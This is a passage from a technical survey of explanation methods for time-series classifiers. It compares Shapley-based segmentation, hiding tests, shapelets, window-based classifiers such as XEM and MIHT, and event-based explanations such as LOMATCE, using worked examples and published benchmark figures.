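For steps 61 to 70 of the pulse detector, this gives ½(1 − 1 + 1 − 0) = 0.5, the same as before. But a window containing a single raised step also scores 0.5, not 0.05. Scored one at a time, the 20 raised steps would total 10, although the output changes by only 1. TSHAP is fast because it doesn't divide the credit among windows.

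Segments may not need to follow a series' natural boundaries. Papadeas and colleagues tested eight ways of cutting series into segments for SHAP, with four classifiers and five datasets. The number of segments affected the quality of the explanations more than the cutting method did, and segments of equal length usually did as well as the others or better, with no extra computation. The main exception was a set of star brightness records with 4,767 time steps, for which some methods produced very uneven segments. Dividing scores by segment length helped most where the segments were uneven.

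Two methods change the unit more radically. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) first groups channels that depend on one another and then looks for change points separately in each group, so its unit is one group of channels during one segment. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses regions that specialists already name, such as the P-wave, the QRS complex (the main spike of a heartbeat) and the T-wave. To hide a region, it generates a plausible replacement instead of inserting a fixed value. It also treats the patient's age and sex as units, which a heat map of the signal alone would leave out. In explanations of a classifier for thickened heart muscle on 40 heartbeats, age had an average absolute score of 1.66, higher than any region of the ECG.

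TIMING uses segments in another way. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) start from Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each value by the average derivative of the output as the whole series grows from zero to its actual size:

IG(t, d) = x(t, d) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αx) / ∂x(t, d) dα

Here F is the probability of the predicted class and α is the scale. Shrinking every value together preserves the shape of the series, so the method never tests how the output changes when the relationship between two time steps breaks. It also feeds the network unnaturally small signals. TIMING shrinks only randomly chosen segments, leaves the rest unchanged and averages over many such choices, but its scores are no longer guaranteed to add up to the change in output.

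### Hiding tests

The usual way to test a map's faithfulness is to hide the values it scores highest, as Arends and colleagues did with ECG classifiers. Jang and colleagues identified a flaw in this test. Suppose one value raises the probability of a class by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3. A good map ranks both highly, but hiding them together leaves the prediction unchanged. The test therefore favours maps whose top values all move the prediction in the same direction.

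The effect was large on intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database, where a network predicted whether patients would die. The researchers ranked the values by their Integrated Gradients scores, with and without the signs, and hid the top 10% each time. The network kept 85.5% of its predictions when the ranking used signs and 97.4% when it didn't, so the same method looks far worse without signs.

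Their alternative, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), hides the values one at a time and adds up every change along the way:

CPD = Σ ‖F(x₍ₖ₎) − F(x₍ₖ₊₁₎)‖₁, for k from 0 to K − 1

F is the full list of class probabilities, and x₍ₖ₎ is the series without its k highest-ranked values. The vertical bars mean the sum of the absolute changes over all classes. With K = 50, the ranking without signs now scored higher, 0.342 against 0.248. TIMING scored 0.366, a small gain over plain Integrated Gradients given standard errors of 0.021. On a dataset of boiler measurements, it scored about twice as high, 1.578 against 0.752.

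CPD can also be misleading. In the pulse detector, hiding the first 19 raised values changes nothing, and hiding the twentieth moves both class probabilities by 1, which gives a CPD of 2. Even a perfect map therefore scores 0 with K = 10, while a map that ranks 30 irrelevant values above the pulse still scores 2 with K = 50.

The fill-in value can reverse the result of a hiding test. Methods tend to score better when the test hides values the same way they do. Menadjiev and colleagues measured how well each method's ranking of units matched the drop in the model's output when each unit was removed, on a scale from −1 to 1. On artificial data, their method scored 0.872 and Integrated Gradients −0.288 when the test replaced each unit with a realistic generated one. With a conventional replacement, their method scored −0.184 and Integrated Gradients 0.568. On real heartbeats, their method scored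 highest under realistic replacement, at 0.828 against at most 0.662 for the other methods. Under conventional replacement, it scored 0.374, behind a SHAP method that uses windows, which scored 0.517.

Papadeas and colleagues found similar disagreements between two tests. One inserts random or average values and ignores units with negative scores, while the other inserts values from a different class and ranks units by the absolute value of their scores. For the MiniRocket classifier on the GunPoint dataset, SHAP did better on one test with zeros as its own fill-in values and on the other with averages.

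*TimeSliver* (2026) keeps only the highest-scored time steps, sets the rest to zero in both the training and the test data, and retrains the network. Because the network is retrained, the zeros are no longer unfamiliar inputs. But the new network may have learned to use whatever steps remained, so its accuracy measures how informative the selected steps are more than how the original network used them.

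### Testing against planted patterns

With artificial data, researchers can compare a map with the pattern they planted. A common measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. At a given cut-off, precision is the share of highlighted values that lie in the planted pattern, and recall is the share of the pattern that is highlighted. Lowering the cut-off traces a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect ranking. A random ranking scores roughly the pattern's share of the input, and the software package *xaitimesynth* (2026) can adjust for this.

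For the pulse detector, random scores would give about 0.10, because the pulse takes up 20 of the 200 values. The Shapley values for single values, 10-step segments and 20-step segments all give 1. The 25-step segments give 0.4, because only 20 of the 50 highlighted values are raised. Overwriting one value at a time gives 0.10, no better than chance.

*CoLaX*, from November 2026, has some of the latest figures. The method computes Shapley values over segments selected using the whole series. Its main competitor, *ShapeX* (2025), scores segments that match learned shapelets without using the rest of the series. Both methods explain Transformer networks in these results. The table gives the AUPRC of six of the nine methods on two artificial datasets and on ECGs with labelled important regions.

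| Method | MCC-E (artificial) | MCC-H (artificial) | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.325 | 0.351 | 0.328 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.363 | 0.436 | 0.418 |
| TimeX++ | 0.368 | 0.639 | 0.660 |
| CoRTX | 0.476 | 0.620 | 0.374 |
| ShapeX | 0.641 | 0.811 | 0.723 |
| CoLaX | 0.933 | 0.977 | 0.741 |

CoLaX was built for data like MCC-E, where identical shapes occur in different contexts. When it can't use the whole series, its score on MCC-E falls from 0.933 to 0.290, but its score on MCC-H falls only to 0.902. On the ECGs, CoLaX leads narrowly, and ShapeX does better on separate measures of precision and recall. The older methods do poorly throughout, including Integrated Gradients, which did well in the tests by Jang and colleagues.

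The two kinds of test can disagree, because the network may not rely on all of the planted pattern. On the artificial dataset Switch-Feature, Jang and colleagues found that the ContraLSP method recovered more of the planted pattern than TIMING, with a recall of 0.851 against 0.434. TIMING did better on the hiding test, with a CPD of 0.208 against 0.158. A developer who wants to know whether the network uses the right evidence should give more weight to the hiding test, despite its problems with fill-in values.

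### Value, shape or position

Even a perfectly faithful map can leave open what the model responds to, as with the highlighted T-wave. For example, one variant of the pulse detector requires 20 consecutive values above 0.5 on channel 1, at any position. Another requires the average of channel 1 over steps 61 to 80 to exceed 0.5. With zeros as fill-in values, the example series has the same Shapley values under the original detector and both variants, 0.05 for each raised value and 0 for everything else. This is because the 20 raised values are interchangeable in each model and together account for the whole change in output. The three models still classify other series differently.

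| What the model responds to | Single spike of height 1 at step 65 | 20-step pulse at steps 21–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Value: anything above 0.5 | "Pulse" | "Pulse" |
| Shape: 20 consecutive steps above 0.5 | "No pulse" | "Pulse" |
| Position: average over steps 61–80 | "No pulse" | "No pulse" |

Overwriting one value at a time fails on the original pulse detector but identifies the shape model. Overwriting any raised value breaks the run of 20, so each raised value scores 1. Every time step scores 0 for the other two models, so this method cannot distinguish between them.

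Some methods recover part of the missing information by scoring properties of the series as well as its regions. The two-unit option in timeXplain shows whether a classifier depends on the overall mean or spread of a series. Menadjiev and colleagues describe each region by named features, such as the height of the main peak and the width of the QRS complex in an ECG. The feature scores add up to the region's score, so a cardiologist can see whether height or width mattered. This works only for features defined beforehand, and the researchers have yet to test whether such explanations help specialists.

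## Classifiers that decide from one time window

Attribution scores depend on how a method hides parts of the input. XEM, the classifier that picked out one second of the atrial fibrillation recording, avoids this dependence because its explanation is the time window it uses to classify.

### From windows to a prediction

In *XEM*, Fauvel and colleagues illustrate the method on a series of five time steps and two channels, using windows two steps long. A series of T steps contains T − w + 1 windows of length w, so this one contains four.

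| Window | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–2 | 10, 6 | 12, 14 |
| Steps 2–3 | 6, 20 | 14, 7 |
| Steps 3–4 | 20, 24 | 7, 25 |
| Steps 4–5 | 24, 30 | 25, 32 |

XEM turns each window into a row of w × D numbers, here four, and labels it with the class of the whole series. It trains an ensemble of decision trees on the rows from all the training series. At each branching point, it also trains an XGBoost classifier and adds its class probabilities to the rows as new columns, so that lower branches can focus on the rows XGBoost misclassified. XEM builds up to 100 trees, each from a random sample of the rows, and combines their predictions by voting.

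To classify a new series, the ensemble gives every window a probability for each class, and XEM assigns the class with the highest probability in any window. In the example, class 1 reaches 0.95 and the other two classes reach 0.6 and 0.7, so XEM assigns class 1. The 0.95 comes from the third window, so XEM shows steps 3 and 4, where channel 2 jumps from 7 to 25 and overtakes channel 1.

Many training rows have a misleading label, because much of a series may have nothing to do with its class. Suppose XEM learns the pulse detector's task with 20-step windows, from equal numbers of all-zero series and series with a pulse at steps 61 to 80. Of the 81 windows in a pulse series, 39 overlap the pulse and 42 contain only zeros. Each pair of series, one from each class, therefore has 123 all-zero windows, 42 of which are labeled "pulse". An ideal classifier would give an all-zero window a probability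 of 0.34 for "pulse" and 0.66 for "no pulse", and a window that overlaps the pulse a probability of 1 for "pulse". XEM would therefore classify every series correctly.

XEM's explanations would be much better for one class than for the other. For a pulse series, XEM would show a window containing at least part of the pulse. For an all-zero series, it would show one of 81 identical windows, although the series belongs to "no pulse" only because all 81 are flat.

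XEM ignores where in the series a window lies, so it can recognise an event whether it happens early or late. This is a disadvantage when position matters. With 20-step windows, XEM could not reproduce the variant of the pulse detector that averages channel 1 over steps 61 to 80, because a pulse at steps 21 to 40 produces the same windows as one at steps 61 to 80.

Relying on one good window may also help with missing data. When Fauvel and colleagues deleted up to half of the values in three movement datasets, XEM's error rate rose by at most 3.7 percentage points. The neural network MLSTM-FCN, with the gaps filled with zeros, did no better than chance once more than a quarter of the values were missing. XEM's trees can handle gaps directly, but the error rate of a random forest trained on the same kind of windows, also with zeros in the gaps, rose by at most 6.4 points.

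### A planted square signal

Fauvel and colleagues tested whether XEM's window falls in the right place, using 100-step artificial series like those in their XCM test. A square signal on channel 1 between steps 60 and 80 marks the positive class. XEM classified all ten test series correctly with a 20-step window and with a two-step window, which covers 2% of the series.

The 20-step window that XEM shows is one of 39 that tied at a probability of 100%. These windows end at steps 62 to 100, and some contain only a small part of the square. The researchers suggest combining all the windows that share the top probability. With two-step windows, the tied windows end at steps 61 to 81 and outline the square almost exactly. With 20-step windows, they cover steps 43 to 100, nearly three times the length of the square.

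The winning window also led by only a small margin. Two-step windows elsewhere in the series reached up to 97.8% confidence, although almost all of them contain only the sine wave that both classes share. High confidence in a window is therefore weak evidence that the window is informative.

Fauvel and colleagues also ran LIME and SHAP on the same trained model to score single values. SHAP scored the edges of the square higher than steps 65 to 75 in the middle, and LIME's scores were similarly uneven. Both methods also gave some weight to the uninformative channel 2. The researchers conclude that LIME and SHAP are not perfectly faithful and can mislead users.

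That conclusion goes further than the test allows, because the researchers compared the maps with the planted signal, not with what the trees compute. A decision tree compares a few values with thresholds and can ignore the rest, so an uneven map may be accurate. The 97.8% outside the square suggests that the trees also partly used the sine wave, so some weight on channel 2 could be correct. XEM's own window covers both channels, so half of the values it highlights are from the irrelevant channel.

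### Window lengths on 30 datasets

For real data, Fauvel and colleagues used the UEA archive, a public collection of 30 multivariate datasets. For each dataset, they tried windows covering 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the series and kept the length with the best accuracy in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on two thirds of the training series and tests on the remaining third. The table counts the datasets by chosen window length.

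| Type of data | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Heart (ECG) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audio | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Other motion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Brain (EEG and MEG) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **All 30 datasets** | **7** | **5** | **4** | **6** | **8** |
| XEM's accuracy below 50% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

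The window covers 62% of the series on average. In eight datasets it covers the entire series, so the explanation shows every value. For Eigen Worms, that is 17,984 steps on six channels, or 107,904 values.

Fauvel and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread over the whole series in audio, brain and motion data but concentrated in one part of the series in heart and human activity data. The human activity datasets support this fairly well, since XEM classified two of them almost perfectly using windows covering 20% of the series. The two heart datasets are much weaker evidence, because each has three classes and XEM's accuracy on them was only 46.7% and 40.0%.

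One of the five low scores in the 20% column, XEM's 20.0% on the hand-gesture dataset ERing, probably reflects faulty data. Nearest-neighbour classification with DTW scored 13.3% on the same dataset, but *MIHT* (Esteban, Zafra and Ventura, 2026) reports 91.5% for the same kind of classifier on a version of ERing with 270 test series instead of 30.

The table lists the most accurate window lengths on the grid, not the shortest that would work. The grid starts at 20%, although the square signal needed only 2%. Choosing a different length from the grid lowered XEM's accuracy by an average of 9.9% relative to its best. The loss was 15.1% on datasets where XEM's accuracy was below 50%, and 4.5% where it was at least 90%. On a dataset with 95% accuracy, a 4.5% loss would lower accuracy to about 91%, so users would see windows of a different length with almost the same accuracy.

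The best length also depends on the classifier. The length selected for a random forest trained on the same kind of windows matched XEM's on only half of the datasets, and where they differed, the forest's was longer in three cases out of four. Chance also affects the selection on small datasets. Atrial fibrillation has 15 training series, so a single series changes the cross-validated accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

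### What the window establishes

The window is a stronger explanation than a heat map in that its probabilities depend only on the values inside it. If someone cut steps 3 and 4 out of the five-step example and classified them alone, XEM would still return class 1 with a probability of 0.95.

Changing the rest of the series can change the prediction. XEM selects the third window only because no other window gives any class a probability above 0.95. If a change to step 1 raised the first window's probability for class 3 to 0.96, XEM would output class 3 even though the third window had not changed. The selected window is therefore not always a sufficient part, meaning one that keeps the prediction unchanged when the rest is hidden or altered. A complete explanation would also have to state that no other window gave any class a higher probability.

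The window also does not show which of its values mattered. In the five-step example, Fauvel and colleagues point to the steep rise on channel 2, but the trees might have used only the value 25, or the values on channel 1. The one-second window in the atrial fibrillation recording contains 256 values. XEM's choice of window is explainable by design, but the ensemble that turns the window's values into a probability is too complicated to follow.

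XEM's windows are fairly easy to interpret for the squash recordings in the Racket Sports dataset. Each recording is three seconds of data from a phone's motion sensors, on six channels, and XEM's windows cover 1.8 seconds, which includes the full stroke. In the forehand example, two channels peak sharply while a third drops. In the backhand example, the first two drop and the third hardly changes. XEM classified 94.1% of the Racket Sports test series correctly, so these windows probably contain a real difference between strokes, whichever values the trees used.

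The atrial fibrillation windows deserve less trust. Besides the non-terminating recording, Fauvel and colleagues show one from each of the other two classes, which XEM also classified correctly, with probabilities of 97.7% and 97.4%. In the recording where the episode ended within a minute, they noticed a smaller dip than usual on channel 2 and a low peak on channel 1. But XEM classified only seven of the 15 test recordings correctly (46.7%), and random guessing among three classes would get about five. This was still the best result among the 11 classifiers compared. The windows accurately show what XEM used, but its low accuracy gives little reason to think they contain signs of the condition.

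With a test set of 15 series, the accuracy is also uncertain. Fauvel and colleagues used the archive's single split into training and test series. *Improving Multivariate Time Series Classification with Class-Wise Training and Model Aggregation* (2026) instead resplits each of 25 UEA datasets 30 times, because results can vary widely between runs.

### When one window of one length fails

Fauvel and colleagues describe three problems with a single window of fixed length, one of which arises when the evidence lies in separate places. They made artificial series in which the negative class has a square signal starting at step 9 and the positive class has that signal and another starting at step 72, each 12 steps long. Windows covering 20%, 40% and 60% of the series gave 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. An 80% window, which covers both signals, gave 100%. But only 24 of the 80 steps that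 XEM gave as its explanation belonged to a square signal, so 70% of the explanation was irrelevant.

The model that depends on the order of a pulse and a dip would cause the same difficulty. In series A, the pulse ends at step 30 and the dip starts at step 61, so a window needs at least 32 steps to include part of both. If the pulse were at steps 1 to 10 and the dip at steps 91 to 100, the window would need at least 82. With the grid above, XEM would have to show the whole series to explain two ten-step events, and the user would still have to work out that the order of the events mattered.

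Classes can also need windows of different lengths. In a test that added a third class with a short triangular wave, a window covering 20% of the series was enough to recognise that class. XEM still needed 80% for the class with two square signals, and it used that length for all three. The extra time steps dilute the explanation and can also cause errors.

The last problem is that the window with the highest probability can give the wrong class. XEM ranked tenth of 11 classifiers on the Libras dataset, which records hand movements from Brazilian sign language. Fauvel and colleagues compare two of its recordings of a circular movement. XEM classified one correctly from steps 23 to 40, with a probability of 93.5%. In the other, the same steps gave "circle" a probability of 86.3%, but steps 0 to 17 gave "anti-clockwise arc" 94.5%, so XEM classified it as an arc. The window shows why XEM made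 the mistake, since the beginning of a circle looks like an arc. Fauvel and colleagues suggest that XEM should also consider the other windows and allow more than one window length.

*Explainable classification of astronomical uncertain time series* (2022) reports that XEM based one supernova classification on steps 136 to 187. XEM's window always covers the same steps on all channels, but according to the paper, the informative stretch may not lie at the same time on every channel.

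### Newer classifiers that select parts of a series

Several later methods combine evidence from more than one window. *Stochastic Sparse Sampling* (2024), a method for medical series of different lengths, scores every window, calibrates the probabilities (adjusts them to match how often such predictions are correct), and then combines them into one prediction. XEM compares uncalibrated probabilities, so one overconfident window can decide the class, as it did for the circle.

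MIHT, the classifier by Esteban and colleagues, cuts each series into overlapping windows, each 21% of the series' length. It trains one decision tree on all the windows, then repeatedly picks the four consecutive windows in each training series that best match that series' class and continues training on those. To classify a new series, it labels every window and assigns the most common label. It then shows the four consecutive windows that best fit that class, although the prediction depends on the labels of all the windows.

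The tree shows which values it uses. On GesturePebbleZ1, a dataset of hand gestures, its most informative test was whether the 36th value in a window was above −4.86. Esteban and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check the highlighted windows, because the public datasets have only one label for each series.

MIHT and XEM share eight datasets with the same numbers of training and test series. The table compares their accuracy.

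| Dataset | XEM's window | XEM | MIHT (21% windows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 20% | 46.7% | 40.0% |
| Stand Walk Jump | 20% | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| Articulary word recognition | 40% | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| Japanese vowels | 40% | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| Character trajectories | 80% | 97.9% | 90.8% |
| Heartbeat | 80% | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Spoken Arabic digits | 80% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| Self-regulation SCP2 | 100% | 55.0% | 55.6% |

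MIHT was never more than about seven points behind XEM, even where XEM used 80% or 100% of the series. XEM may therefore need long windows partly because it has to decide from a single window, while MIHT can combine votes from many short ones. The heart datasets are weak evidence either way, since each has 15 test series and the gap is one recording on atrial fibrillation and four on Stand Walk Jump. Across all 28 of its datasets, MIHT averaged 59.7% accuracy, ahead of 11 other classifiers. However, for competitors that need series of equal length, Esteban and colleagues cut unequal series down to the shortest one, which put those competitors at a disadvantage.

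Other classifiers score single time steps instead of windows. Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*, present MILLET, a modification for neural networks that normally average over time before they classify. MILLET computes a class score ŷ(t, c) and a weight a(t) between 0 and 1 for each step, and the series' score for class c is

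Y(c) = (1/T) Σₜ a(t) ŷ(t, c).

The product a(t) ŷ(t, c) is the exact contribution of step t, so MILLET needs no separate attribution method. But averaging over all steps can dilute a short event. If 20 of 1,000 steps each contribute 10 and the rest contribute 0, the average is only 0.2.

SEA-Net (Rehman and Mondal, 2026) averages only the steps with the highest contributions for each class. If it kept 10% of the steps in this example, the average would be 2. The steps need not be adjacent, so SEA-Net can combine separate events without showing everything between them.

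Rehman and Mondal tested SEA-Net on WebTraffic, an artificial dataset by Early and colleagues with ten classes and 1,008 steps per series, in which the location of each class's signature is known. SEA-Net classified 93.1% of the test series correctly, compared with 88.8% for a MILLET network that they trained the same way. They also scored how well each model ranked the signature's steps above the others, from 0 to 1, and SEA-Net scored 0.765 to MILLET's 0.681. On 85 real univariate datasets, SEA-Net was slightly less accurate than MILLET (81.0% against 82.7%), but it has a tenth as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

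They also varied the share of steps that SEA-Net keeps. The ranking score was 0.722 with all steps, 0.732 with half and 0.755 with 10% (101 steps), but fell with 5%. They ran each setting only once, so the differences are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that a model can keep too few steps as well as too many. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Soft Sparse Shapes for Efficient Time-Series Classification*, likewise warn that discarding all but a few subsequences can remove useful ones. *INSHAPE* (2026) lets the selection vary with the series, choosing several segments of different lengths up to a maximum total.

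SEA-Net's prediction depends on more than the 101 steps it keeps. Before it scores a step, several layers of filters combine that step with its surroundings, and each layer reaches further, so a single score can depend on hundreds of steps on either side. XEM's windows are often much longer, but no value outside a window can affect that window's probabilities.

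## Explaining with shapes, events and patterns across channels

XEM's window for the atrial fibrillation recording contained 256 values, and its developers had to search them by eye for a shape that might matter. Other methods return the shape, describe it in words, or specify how several shapes must be arranged.

### Shapelets

Shapelets, as Rojat and colleagues describe them, are the subsequences that best represent a class. To check whether a series x contains a shapelet s of length L, a classifier compares s with every window of that length and keeps the smallest distance:

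d(s, x) = min over i of Σⱼ [ x(i + j − 1) − s(j) ]², with j from 1 to L

The table compares the shapelet (1, 3, 1), a small spike, with the series P = (0, 1, 3, 2, 0, 0) and Q = (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0).

| Window | Values in P | Distance | Values in Q | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–3 | 0, 1, 3 | 9 | 0, 1, 1 | 5 |
| Steps 2–4 | 1, 3, 2 | **1** | 1, 1, 1 | **4** |
| Steps 3–5 | 3, 2, 0 | 6 | 1, 1, 0 | 5 |
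| Steps 4–6 | 2, 0, 0 | 11 | 1, 0, 0 | 10 |

The smallest distances are 1 for P and 4 for Q, so with a threshold of 2.5, only P contains the shapelet. Training searches for the shapelets and thresholds that best separate the labelled series.

The original way to find shapelets is to try every subsequence in the training data, which is slow. GunPoint's 50 training series of 150 steps contain 6,050 windows of length 30, and comparing each window with all the others takes about 37 million comparisons for that length alone. Newer methods start from arbitrary shapes and adjust them during training. According to *ShapeX*, these learned shapelets usually capture patterns that recur across the dataset and no longer belong to a particular class.

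A heat map of P would give high scores to steps 2 to 4. The shapelet also shows what those values look like and how closely another series has to match them, and it can match a spike at any position. *Feature-based time-series analysis* (Fulcher, 2017) gives an example from heart failure research. A researcher using shapelets might learn that patients' ECGs have a characteristic shape just after the upper chambers activate, while one who summarises each whole recording with a few statistics might learn that patients' heartbeat intervals have lower entropy, meaning that they are more regular.

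Whether a window matches a shapelet depends on how the method prepares the data. Many methods first standardise each window by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The window (0.1, 0.3, 0.1) then matches the shapelet (1, 3, 1) perfectly, although its spike is a tenth as high. A reader who sees only the drawn shape cannot tell whether its height matters.

If a classifier takes shapelet distances as its input, the distance and threshold are part of its computation. For any other classifier, a match shows only that a series resembles the shapelet. For example, a natural shapelet for the pulse detector's "pulse" class is a run of 20 ones, but the detector outputs "pulse" if any single value on channel 1 exceeds 0.5.

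| Channel 1 | Distance to the shapelet | Pulse detector's output |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps at height 1 | 0 | "Pulse" |
| 20 steps at height 0.4 | 7.2 | "No pulse" |
| One step at height 1 | 19 | "Pulse" |
| All zeros | 20 | "No pulse" |

No threshold on the distance reproduces these outputs, because any threshold loose enough to include the single spike also includes the low pulse. Although the shapelet accurately depicts the example series, it describes the model poorly.

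### Testing learned shapelets on a classifier

ShapeX uses shapelets to choose which parts of a series to test, then measures how the classifier responds to them. It first learns a small set of shapelets and slides each along the series, measuring how similar the two are at every time step. At each step, it rescales the similarities to add up to 1 across the shapelets. The steps where a shapelet's share exceeds a threshold form a segment, and ShapeX computes a Shapley value for each segment from the classifier's outputs. The shares are relative, so they show which shapelet fits a step best, even if none fits well.

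To hide a segment, ShapeX replaces it with a straight line between the segment's first and last values. This avoids the sudden jumps that zeros can create, but the result depends on where the segment starts and ends. In the pulse detector's example series, a segment covering steps 61 to 80 starts and ends at 1, so the line is 1 throughout. Hiding the segment changes nothing, and the pulse scores 0. If the segment is one step longer at each end, the line runs from 0 to 0, the pulse disappears and the segment scores 1.

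The shapelets come from the training series and their true labels, not from the classifier that ShapeX explains. The quality of the explanation depends heavily on these shapelets. On ECGs with labelled important regions, ShapeX reached an AUPRC (a measure of how well a map ranks the labelled steps above the others) of 0.72. Removing only the training term that keeps shapelets close to real subsequences lowered the score to 0.24, and removing only the term that keeps them different from one another lowered it to 0.37. Using shapelets from ShapeFormer, a classifier built on shapelets, gave 0.47. Replacing the straight lines with zeros made little difference (0.71). The explained network was the same throughout, so these differences come from the explanation method.

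In a test on 112 public datasets that altered the lowest-scored time steps first, the classifier's performance also held up better on average with ShapeX than with rival methods. Equal-length segments did worse than ShapeX's shapelet-based ones on the two real datasets where they were tried. This seems to conflict with the finding by Papadeas and colleagues that equal-length segments usually do as well as other ways of cutting a series. Their test was broader, with five datasets and four classifiers, so the advantage of shapelet-based segments is probably not general.

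Implet, another method from 2025, works in the opposite direction, starting with an ordinary attribution for the classifier. It finds unbroken runs of high scores and groups runs with similar shapes and scores. If a network relies on a burst of electrical noise, ShapeX may miss it because the burst may not resemble any shapelet learned from the labels. Implet can find the burst, but only if the attribution highlights it. The developers of CoLaX tested both methods on four artificial datasets from the ShapeX paper. Implet's AUPRC was between 0.17 and 0.53, while ShapeX's was between 0.61 and 0.81. The developers caution that the planted patterns in these datasets may favour methods that highlight whole subsequences.

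The ShapeX paper calls its scores causal because hiding a segment is an intervention on the classifier's input. *CoLaX* calls its explanations correlational, although it hides segments in the same way. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since both sets of scores describe how the classifier responds and neither shows what causes a disease.

### When the same pattern has a different meaning

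A spike in heart rate may be normal during exercise and worrying at rest. CoLaX (2026) is designed for cases like this. It has two parts that its developers train together on labelled data. One learns a small set of patterns, much as ShapeX does. The other reads the full series and summarises it as a list of numbers. CoLaX compares this summary with each pattern k to get a weight w(k) between 0 and 1, which can differ from series to series. It then adjusts the pattern's similarity A(t, k) at each step:

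A′(t, k) = w(k) × A(t, k) × (1 + α c(t))

Here c(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how clearly the series around step t fits one of several learned types of background, and α sets how much c(t) affects A′. Stretches where A′ exceeds a threshold become segments. Suppose the similarity is 0.8, the threshold is 0.5 and α is 0. The stretch becomes a segment in a series where the pattern's weight is 0.9, because A′ is 0.72, but not in a series where the weight is 0.3, because A′ is then 0.24.

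CoLaX then computes a Shapley value for each segment by hiding combinations of segments from the classifier. Each time step gets the largest absolute Shapley value of any segment that covers it. The map therefore does not show whether a segment counted for or against the predicted class. CoLaX never tests time steps outside every segment, so they score 0 even if the classifier relies on them.

The four artificial datasets have series of 800 steps. In the two MCC datasets, the classes differ in how many times a pattern occurs, and in the two MTC datasets they differ in which pattern occurs. The ending "E" means the patterns are as tall as the wave around them, and "H" means they are taller. The table gives the AUPRC of the methods above and of a version of CoLaX that uses the same pattern weights for every series.

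| Method | MCC-E | MCC-H | MTC-E | MTC-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implet | 0.382 | 0.525 | 0.174 | 0.431 |
| ShapeX | 0.641 | 0.811 | 0.610 | 0.679 |
| CoLaX, fixed weights | 0.284 | 0.785 | 0.660 | 0.819 |
| CoLaX | 0.933 | 0.977 | 0.723 | 0.920 |

CoLaX beat the strongest competitor, ShapeX, by 30% on average and by 46% on MCC-E. Part of this gain has little to do with context, since the version with fixed weights also beat ShapeX on both MTC datasets. Weights that depend on the series matter most on MCC-E, where fixing them lowered the score from 0.933 to 0.284.

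The two papers also disagree about why older methods do badly on the "E" datasets. The developers of CoLaX blame context, because identical patterns occur under different conditions in these datasets. The developers of ShapeX point out that the patterns do not stand out in height, and suspect that the older methods mostly highlight outliers. The second explanation fits the datasets better, because the classes in MCC-H also depend on how often a pattern occurs, but TimeX++ (an older method that learns which parts of a series to keep) scored 0.639 on MCC-H and 0.368 on MCC-E.

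CoLaX's advantage is much smaller on real data. On the ECGs, CoLaX led narrowly in AUPRC, but ShapeX had higher average precision over all cut-offs (0.840 against 0.765) and higher average recall (0.696 against 0.674). The reference regions for these scores are the main spikes of the heartbeat, which specialists consider important, but the classifier may rely on something else. On 36 public datasets without reference regions, no method was consistently best. In a test with two channels, CoLaX had a higher AUPRC than ShapeX (0.535 against 0.488), but TimeX++ had the best average recall.

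One comparison in the CoLaX paper looks worse for ShapeX than it is. On ECG5000, a dataset of single heartbeats stretched or compressed to 140 steps, ShapeX's patterns responded mainly to the last ten steps, where the resizing can leave artefacts. CoLaX's patterns responded to the T-wave and the main spike. These responses come from the parts that each method trains for itself, and the researchers acknowledge that the responses do not measure faithfulness to the explained classifier. If the classifier had also learned to use the artefacts, a faithful explanation would have to highlight the end of the series.

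Earlier methods also take some account of the rest of the series. For example, a model might output "two" if a series contains two separate pulses and "fewer" otherwise. In a series with two pulses, hiding either one changes the output, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. In a series with one pulse, hiding it doesn't change the output, so an identical pulse scores 0. The scores differ because the classifier processes the whole altered series in every run. The summary in CoLaX mainly affects which segments the method tests.

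A correctly identified pattern can still mislead a reader who does not see the rest of the sequence. Someone who sees one of the two pulses as the reason for the output "two" would expect the same output for any series with that pulse, and would be wrong about every series with only one. Similarly, every beat in an irregular heart rhythm may have a normal shape, because the irregularity is in the gaps between beats. A map can highlight each beat correctly without showing a doctor what is abnormal. CoLaX does not fully solve this problem, because its final output is still one score per time step. It uses the summary of the series to choose segments, but a person cannot read the summary.

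### Rises, falls, peaks and troughs

With a shapelet or a highlighted segment, readers also have to describe the shape themselves. LOMATCE describes each shape as one of four kinds of event. A rise or a fall has a start time, a duration and an average slope, and a peak or a trough has a time and a value. *Interpreting Black-Box Time Series Classifiers using Parameterised Event Primitives* (Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio, 2024) introduced the method, and *LOMATCE* (2025) presented the full version.

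Like LIME, LOMATCE makes altered copies of a series and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. It works in five steps.

1. It overwrites random stretches of the series with fill-in values, such as zeros or the average of the series, to make many altered copies.
2. It gives each copy the weight exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the copy's distance from the original under dynamic time warping and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
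3. It finds every rise, fall, peak and trough in every copy and groups similar events of the same kind, for example peaks that occur at about the same time with about the same height.
4. It counts how many events from each group each copy contains.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from these counts, with a penalty on large coefficients.

The coefficients are the importance scores, and LOMATCE shows the events from the original series that belong to the highest-scoring groups. An explanation might consist of a peak at step 40 and a ten-step fall starting at step 41, each with a score.

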